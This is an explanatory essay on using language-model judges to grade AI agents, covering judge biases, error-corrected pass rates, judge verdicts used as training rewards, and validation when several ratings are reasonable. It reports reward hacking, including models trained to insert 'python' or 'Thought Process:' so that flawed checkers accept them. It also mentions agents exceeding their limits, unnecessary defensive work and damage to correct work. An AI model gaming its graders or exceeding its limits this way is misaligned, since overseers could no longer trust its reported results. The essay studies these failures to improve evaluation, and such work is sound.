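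Showing a model judge a reference answer with its score can pull the judge's scores towards that score. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested this on five judges in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. A reference with full marks changed between 35% and 49% of the judges' scores, but generally brought them closer to people's scores. When the reference had a mark of 1 to 4, three of the judges tended to give the new response a similar mark. Even reversing the rubric's levels to run from 5 down to 1 changed 20% to 46% of the scores.

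Full-mark references helped Li and colleagues' judges, which scored each response with a rubric and had the reference as an example of top work. Subramanian's results on tasks with many good responses may seem to conflict with this, but those judges had to check for agreement with the reference. Instructions for judging an agent's actions should therefore state that the recorded action is one acceptable choice and that others may be just as good.

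Judges also prefer certain styles. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown with headings and bullet points. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Readability doesn't fully explain this preference, because on 30 of the pairs, two people preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

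Soumik found weaker evidence that judges prefer answers from their own model family, as these preferences varied and didn't consistently follow family. The effect of length also varied by judge. Three judges preferred padded answers, GPT-4o was neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones.

These biases affect an agent's messages more than its tool calls, because a call to look up a reservation leaves no room for style. They can still matter if the judge reads the agent's explanations, but a reference can help. Jev, one of Subramanian's decision models, was 13 points less accurate when the wrong answer was more elaborate, and giving it a reference removed almost all of the difference.

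### What an observed pass rate means

If an evaluator knows how often a judge makes each kind of error, it can correct the score. Let p be the true share of acceptable actions, FR the share of acceptable actions that the judge rejects, and FA the share of unacceptable actions that it accepts. The judge passes the acceptable actions it recognises and the unacceptable ones it misses, so:

observed pass rate = p · (1 − FR) + (1 − p) · FA = FA + (1 − FR − FA) · p

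Solving for p gives:

p = (observed pass rate − FA) / (1 − FR − FA)

If a judge accepts 90% of acceptable actions and 20% of unacceptable ones, FR is 0.1, FA is 0.2 and the factor 1 − FR − FA is 0.7. An agent with a true rate of 70% then scores 0.2 + 0.7 · 0.7, or 69%, and one with a true rate of 30% scores 0.2 + 0.7 · 0.3, or 41%. The better agent's score is close to correct only because the two errors nearly cancel. The gap between the agents shrinks from 40 points to 28.

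The same judge's precision also differs between the two agents, at 91% for the better one and 66% for the worse. Its precision on one benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of its precision on another where agents succeed more or less often.

When both agents face the same error rates, the ranking stays correct as long as the factor is positive. It can reverse when the judge recognises one agent's good actions more often than the other's:

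| | True rate | Acceptable actions accepted | Unacceptable actions accepted | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, with valid but unusual actions | 75% | 80% | 10% | 62.5% |
| Second agent, with more familiar actions | 70% | 95% | 10% | 69.5% |

This is the same problem as an answer key that covers one agent's habits better than another's. Correcting both scores with the judge's average error rates gives 67.7% for the first agent and 76.8% for the second, which is still the wrong order. Correcting each score with the judge's error rates for that agent recovers 75% and 70%. WebJudge's results suggest that such differences occur in practice, since it understated Claude Computer Use 3.7's score by 9 points and Operator's by 3.

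The correction also magnifies uncertainty, because it divides by a number below 1. Suppose the evaluator estimates the first judge's error rates from 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable actions. For an agent with a true rate of 70%, the uncertainty in those estimates alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 3.5 points, however many more actions the judge scores. If an agent's observed rate is below FA, the corrected rate is negative. Unless this happened by chance, the estimated error rates don't apply to that agent.

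### When the verdict becomes a reward

The same factor, 1 − FR − FA, matters when a judge's verdicts train an agent. Gupta and Joshi explain that GRPO subtracts the group average, which cancels the constant FA. If the errors are random, this leaves the true signal multiplied by the factor. Training is mostly just slower while the factor is positive, but it stops working when the factor is zero and makes the model worse when the factor is negative.

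Models can tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment in the survey, a model trained with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with correct rewards. But another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so the formula doesn't predict every result.

False rejections deny the model credit for good attempts. If the rejections follow a pattern, they also bias what the model learns, as step matching does. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English.

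False acceptances are more dangerous when a model can learn to produce them. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues that the survey describes, a checker wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python". The model's real accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When including the word worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to do it. In another case, a judge tended to approve openings that sounded like reasoning, and 94% of the model's outputs came to consist only of "Thought Process:".

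An error rate measured before training can therefore be misleading. A loophole the agent rarely uses adds almost nothing to FA at first, but training can make the agent use it all the time.

Wang, Gu and colleagues tested judges as rewards for a phone agent, using tasks from AndroidWorld. Accuracy here means agreement with people's verdicts, and the last column shows the best success rate on the easier tasks:

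| Source of the reward | Accuracy | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's rules | 94.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% |

More accurate rewards gave better agents. But the rules also decided the final success rates, which favours the agent trained on those rules. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2's precision was 93.7% and Qwen's was 80.2%, so the difference between their agents may be due to false acceptances. This evidence is weak because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

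One response is to learn only from rejections. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program that fails a software test is wrong, but one that passes may be wrong too. On one set of programming problems, 64.5% of a model's programs that passed the public tests were still wrong. The paper's method makes rejected answers less likely and never directly rewards accepted ones. For a 4-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of problems solved within 16 tries from 46.9% to 52.9%, averaged over five benchmarks, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 48.9%.

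The advantage was much less clear when a language model did the checking. On mathematics problems, the smaller of two models scored slightly higher with the new method than with GRPO (75.3% vs. 74.4%), while the larger scored slightly lower (76.5% vs. 77.0%).

Training only on rejections requires the rejections to be reliable, and those from graders of agents often aren't. Step matching, for example, is reliable only when it finds a match. The judges that Subramanian tested on web agents rejected between 35% and 65% of real successes, so training on their rejections alone could suppress a lot of good behaviour.

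### Why the training record is not enough

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer can't, in general, notice false acceptances by studying the training data. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses automatic verdicts as the reward.

Suppose a judge accepts either asking about the date or cancelling the booking as an agent's first action, but only one of two airlines allows cancelling first. If the judge gives the same verdicts for both airlines, the agent gets the same rewards, learns the same behaviour and leaves the same record at each. A program that reads only this record can't determine whether the accepted cancellations were mistakes, however much data it has.

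Moya and colleagues prove that such a program can't reliably detect whether any accepted answers are wrong, or identify which ones are. It also can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. Training that makes an accepted action rarer helps if the action is wrong but does harm if it is right. For the same reason, the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, can't guarantee an improvement. A person who knows the airline's rules can do better, because the record doesn't contain those rules.

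Their remedy is to check whether some of the accepted answers are really correct. They compute the change to the model that would make the errors they find less likely, then remove the part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate. If the judge accepts every correct answer, the acceptance rate is the probability of a correct answer plus the probability of an accepted error, so making accepted errors less likely without changing that rate must make correct answers more likely.

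They tested this on a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere. The results on new prompts were:

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GRPO without audits | 2.2% |
| With audits of a quarter of the accepted answers | 95.2% |
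| With audits of all accepted answers | 97.2% |

Without audits, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, so the reward gave the impression of near-perfect training.

The experiment favoured audits. The model had one obvious shortcut, so a few audited examples showed what most of the errors looked like, and the audits were always right. An airline agent could find many ways to get a judge to accept wrong actions. The theory also assumes no false rejections, which clearly doesn't hold for current judges of web agents.

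In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, occasional access to a perfect checker was less effective. Using it at every tenth training step was enough to make a lasting plateau in accuracy temporary. Preventing a collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the model kept using the trick.

Audits also have to continue as the agent changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. An error rate measured on an older agent may therefore understate the grader's errors on a newer, stronger one.

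## How should a judge be validated when several ratings are reasonable?

An evaluator can measure how often a judge makes each kind of error by comparing the judge's verdicts with people's. This assumes that people know the right verdict, but some actions don't have a single right one. For example, τ²-bench's airline policy is unclear about whether an agent may get around the ban on changing basic-economy flights by upgrading the passenger first.

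Claude Opus 4.5 did this, and the benchmark scored the attempt as a failure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution legitimate, but adds that in other contexts, clever ways around an intended constraint could count as reward hacking (gaming a rule or objective in a way its author didn't intend). A judge could therefore reject the attempt, as the benchmark did, or accept it, as Anthropic did, without clearly being wrong.

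*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a person or model may consider more than one rating of the same item reasonable. So several actions can be acceptable, and it can also be unclear whether a particular action is acceptable.

### Why two ratings of the same action can differ

Suppose two airline employees review the upgrade followed by the flight change. One marks it acceptable and the other marks it unacceptable.

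Two raters may disagree about the policy. One thinks it is enough for each step to be allowed, while the other thinks the rule exists to stop people from changing cheap tickets. Each would give the same answer again next week, and only a clearer policy would settle the disagreement.

Two raters who tick different boxes may also hold the same view. Each thinks both readings are reasonable, but the form allows only one answer. The uncertainty is then within each rater, who might tick the other box on another day.

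One of the raters may instead have made a mistake, such as overlooking that the ticket was basic economy. That rater would change the rating after rechecking the reservation.

Two raters may give different ratings because one made a mistake, because they genuinely disagree, or because they are uncertain, and the ratings alone don't show which. Discussion is a good way to remove mistakes, but requiring raters to agree on one verdict also hides genuine disagreement and uncertainty. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of research on judges of code, objects that combining several ratings into one "gold label" erases legitimate alternatives. It also points out that raters' personal preferences can decide the verdict when a task leaves it open.

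### What happens to contested cases

Many evaluators don't compare their judges' ratings with human ratings. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) cites an analysis of text-generation research, which found that fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

Benchmarks that use human labels often remove the contested cases. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether agents recognise risks, had three people classify each sampled action, and all three chose the same type for only 54 of 77 actions. It dropped four samples because the scenario was ambiguous and four more because the agent's action or thought "admitted multiple defensible labels". *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for computer-use agents, excluded six of 216 trajectories because its two annotators disagreed. Its judge matched the annotators on 202 of the other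 210, or 96.2%. Including the six would put agreement between 93.5% and 96.3%, so excluding them made little difference.

Other evaluators keep these cases but settle on one verdict for each. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), which measures unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, had two experts discuss every disagreement until they reached a consensus, and used only the consensus records to validate the judge. Wang and colleagues also had their annotators discuss disagreements about phone agents until they agreed on a single label.

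*ScopeBench* (2026) shows how much contested cases can matter. It tests whether agents that look for security flaws stay within the limits they were given. In one task, an agent may try to open a restricted support ticket but must not change the ticket's owner. Five people independently marked forbidden tool calls in 100 trajectories, and a majority vote decided whether each trajectory contained a violation. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with the majority on 91. The reported figures imply this breakdown:

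| How the five people voted | Trajectories | Judge agreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| All saw a violation | 57 | 57 |
| Three or four saw a violation | 17 | 17 |
| One or two saw a violation | 15 | 7 |
| Nobody saw a violation | 11 | 10 |

The judge was right on 98.5% of the unanimous cases but agreed with the majority on only 75% of the contested ones. Its false rejection rate was 35% (9 of 26) on trajectories that the majority considered acceptable and 9% (1 of 11) on those that everyone considered acceptable. In most of its apparent errors, at least one person agreed with the judge, so these are disagreements about how strict a judge should be. The results may slightly overstate the judge's accuracy, because its developers had access to these trajectories while building it.

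### Forced choice and response sets

Most rating forms use forced choice, where the rater must pick exactly one rating even if several seem reasonable. The alternative is to collect a response set, which contains every rating the rater considers reasonable. A response set can contain several right answers, unlike a candidate set in partial-label learning, which has only one.

Guerdan and colleagues describe how the two are related in an earlier version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025). For one item, let θ be the list of probabilities that a rater has each possible response set, and O the list of probabilities that a rater picks each rating under forced choice. F is a table of the probabilities that raters with a given response set pick each rating. Then:

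O = Fθ

With two ratings, "acceptable" and "unacceptable", there are three response sets. Let y be the share of raters who consider only "acceptable" reasonable, n the share who consider only "unacceptable" reasonable, and b the share who consider both reasonable. If raters in the last group pick "acceptable" with probability f, the equation becomes:

share picking "acceptable" = y + f · b

share picking "unacceptable" = n + (1 − f) · b

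The full model also allows for mistakes. A second table, E, contains the probabilities that a rater who would endorse one response set after careful thought gives a different one, so O = FEθ.

An evaluator who collects forced choices sees O and usually can't work back to θ. Suppose two groups of ten experts review the upgrade and flight change:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Consider only "acceptable" reasonable | 6 | 2 |
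| Consider only "unacceptable" reasonable | 4 | 0 |
| Consider both reasonable | 0 | 8 |
| Pick "acceptable" under forced choice | 6 | 6 |

In the second group, half of the eight undecided experts pick "acceptable", so both groups split six to four. But four experts in the first group think the agent was wrong, and nobody in the second group is sure it was.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters make no mistakes, their response sets (the ratings each rater considers reasonable) can be recovered from forced choices only if the task is fully specified, meaning it has one option for each possible response set. To fully specify a yes-or-no task, it is enough to add a third option, "both are reasonable", and tell raters to choose it whenever that is true.

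The evaluator then has to combine the ratings and compare them with the judge's. There are four main ways to do this:

| What the evaluator keeps | First group | Second group | Measure of agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common choice | Acceptable | Acceptable | Share of matching verdicts, or Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance |
| The share picking each rating | 60% and 40% | 60% and 40% | KL divergence |
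| Every rating that at least half consider reasonable | Acceptable | Both | Coverage: whether the judge's rating is in the set |
| The share considering each rating reasonable | 60% and 40% | 100% and 80% | Mean squared error |

The first two methods use forced choices and give the same result for both groups; only the last two distinguish them. Most published validations use the first method.

### How agreement can pick the wrong judge

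Suppose experts rate 100 actions. They consider 30 clearly acceptable and 30 clearly unacceptable, and they think either verdict is reasonable for the other 40. A judge agrees with them about which verdicts are reasonable for every action. When forced to choose one verdict for each of the 40 open cases, the experts always pick "unacceptable" and the judge always picks "acceptable". Their chosen verdicts therefore match on only 60% of the actions, despite their underlying agreement.

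A second judge rates all 40 open cases as clearly unacceptable. Its forced choices match the experts' every time, but its ratings show none of the doubt that the experts have about these cases.

The airline now decides to treat an action as acceptable if at least half of the experts consider that verdict reasonable, which makes 70 actions acceptable. The same rule applied to the judges' response sets gives these results:

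| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement under forced choice | 60% | 100% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.31 | 1 |
| Mean squared error on response sets | 0 | 0.4 |
| Decisions that match the experts' | 100% | 60% |

With forced-choice ratings, we would pick the second judge, which would wrongly reject 40 of the 70 acceptable actions. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't help, because the experts and the first judge differ consistently.

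In simulations with 50 artificial judges, Guerdan and colleagues found that all the measures worked about equally well when people and judges leaned in the same direction in cases where several ratings were reasonable. The measures based on the most common choice did badly when people and judges leaned in opposite directions.

### The experiments

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. The judges selected through validation with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

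"Worse" here means worse at the judge's eventual job, filtering content. An item counts as toxic, for example, if the share of raters who include "toxic" in their response sets reaches a threshold τ. A judge's performance is the share of items on which its ratings and people's ratings lead to the same decision to allow or suppress. The 31% is the largest shortfall, not a typical one. In one example from Guerdan's notes on the study's code, forced choice ranked the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, fourth.

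Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets in these experiments because the datasets contained only forced choices. They assumed a probability, β, that someone who picked the negative rating would also have considered the positive one reasonable, and repeated the analysis for a range of values. They took these values from the judges, since a model can give both a forced choice and a response set. When judges rated whether summaries were fluent, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. The experiments therefore show what could go wrong if people treat open cases as some models do, but we don't know how often people do.

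The earlier version of the paper tested eight models. For fluency, one measure based on forced choices selected GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead increased the error in that estimate by 28 percentage points. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Cohen's κ selected the same judge as the more direct test.

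Mean squared error on response sets was the best measure for selecting judges at every β tested. A version of KL divergence that needs only forced choices worked nearly as well until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

These tasks all involved rating text, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with agent actions. But the problem has the same cause in both cases, a form with too few options.

### A procedure for agent actions

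The sample should include several agents. *ScopeBench*'s judge assessed eight, but *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents, validated its judge on 128 trajectories from a single configuration of Claude Opus 4.6. That sample can't show whether the judge is equally fair to agents that behave differently. A random sample may also contain very few unusual strategies, so an evaluator should look for them, for example by searching for rare sequences of tool calls or attempts on which the judge and a checker disagree. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of agents that damage correct work when falsely accused of an error, describes a protocol for choosing 60 trajectories that cover every type of task, subject area, outcome and score level.

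Deliberately oversampling some kinds of trajectory distorts a judge's measured error rates unless the evaluator weights the results. For a second check, *ScopeBench* sampled 50 trajectories that its judge had flagged and 50 that it hadn't. An expert found violations in 36 of the flagged trajectories and none of the others, so the judge had wrongly flagged 14 of the 64 acceptable trajectories, or 22%. But the judge had flagged only 27% of the full set. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 8 of every 100 trajectories and correctly clear 73, which makes the false rejection rate 9.5%.

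The experts should work independently, without knowing which agent acted or what the judge decided. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, three experts got the same information as the judge, so any disagreement was about the judging itself. But experts who can't see the database will overlook the same mistakes as a judge that can't see it, so it makes sense to show them the full record afterwards and let them revise their ratings.

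Each expert should mark every verdict that a well-informed person could reasonably give, and cite the policy clause or step that supports each one. The citations make mistakes easier to find. If two experts still differ after checking the evidence, the evaluator should keep both ratings. The judge should answer the same question in the same format as the experts.

The evaluator should count false rejections and false acceptances separately, because a judge can have high overall agreement and still be useless. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), three language models checked pairs of sentences from a grammar test. People had failed to support the intended answer in 5.5% of the pairs. Using forced choice, the three models together agreed with people about which pairs were sound 95% of the time, about the same as if they had approved every pair,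 and found only 11% of the bad pairs.

A count of zero errors also needs a confidence interval. *ScopeBench*'s expert found no violations in the 50 unflagged trajectories they checked, but at 95% confidence, up to 6% of all unflagged trajectories could still contain one. If 6% did, the judge would be missing almost a fifth of all violations.

Finally, the results should show the contested cases on their own. Here is an invented example with 200 actions:

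| Experts' view | Actions | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly acceptable | 110 | 99 |
| Contested | 30 | 21 |
| Clearly unacceptable | 60 | 6 |

The judge wrongly rejects 10% of the clearly acceptable actions and wrongly accepts 10% of the clearly unacceptable ones. Of all the actions, 15% are contested, and the judge accepts 70% of those, so it is lenient when in doubt. If these 200 actions came from one agent, its true score would be 55% if the airline rejects every contested action and 70% if it accepts them all. A second agent at 60% could be better or worse, depending on the airline's choice. The evaluator should make such a table for each agent, because agents that find unusual solutions probably have more contested actions.

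### Objections

The airline should fix its policy if it can. Clearer rating tasks also save money. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful as three on an underspecified one. But some doubt usually remains. *ScopeBench*'s maintainers check every task for ambiguous limits, and people still disagreed on 32 of the 100 trajectories.

Response sets may also cost more to collect because raters have to consider every option, although for a yes-or-no verdict, ticking both may be quicker than choosing one. The larger expense is having several raters per item, since Guerdan and colleagues find that one to three ratings usually capture too little of the variation. An evaluator who already has forced choices can collect both kinds of rating for about 100 items, estimate F from them, and apply it to the rest. In the experiments this worked almost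 as well as full response sets, but those 100 pairs were simulated too. The experiments also used the same β for every item in a task, whereas people rating agents might resolve doubts about a refund more strictly than doubts about a question.

A more serious worry is that raters will accept too much. If they tick both boxes every time, any verdict is in the response set and every judge gets perfect coverage. Guerdan replies in the notes that forcing a choice only hides the uncertainty. That is true when raters are really unsure, but it doesn't address lazy raters. An evaluator can catch lazy raters by including some actions whose correct verdict is known, such as cancelling a booking when the passenger only wanted to change it, and checking whether anyone ticks both boxes for them. Requiring a reason for each verdict also makes ticking both boxes more work than ticking one.

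Someone also has to decide whose ratings count and where to set the threshold. Passengers may find the upgrade and flight change reasonable, while the staff who set fares may not. In the second group of ten experts, all ten consider "acceptable" reasonable and eight also consider "unacceptable" reasonable, so an airline could accept the action because nobody is sure it is wrong or reject it because most see a case against it. Forced choice also requires choosing a group of raters and a rule for combining their answers.

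Mixing groups of raters is also a problem, because the model assumes that raters with the same response set resolve doubts in the same way. If staff pick "unacceptable" when unsure and passengers pick "acceptable", a table F estimated from staff will give the wrong response sets for passengers. The evaluator then needs a separate estimate of F for each group and should report the judge's agreement with each group.
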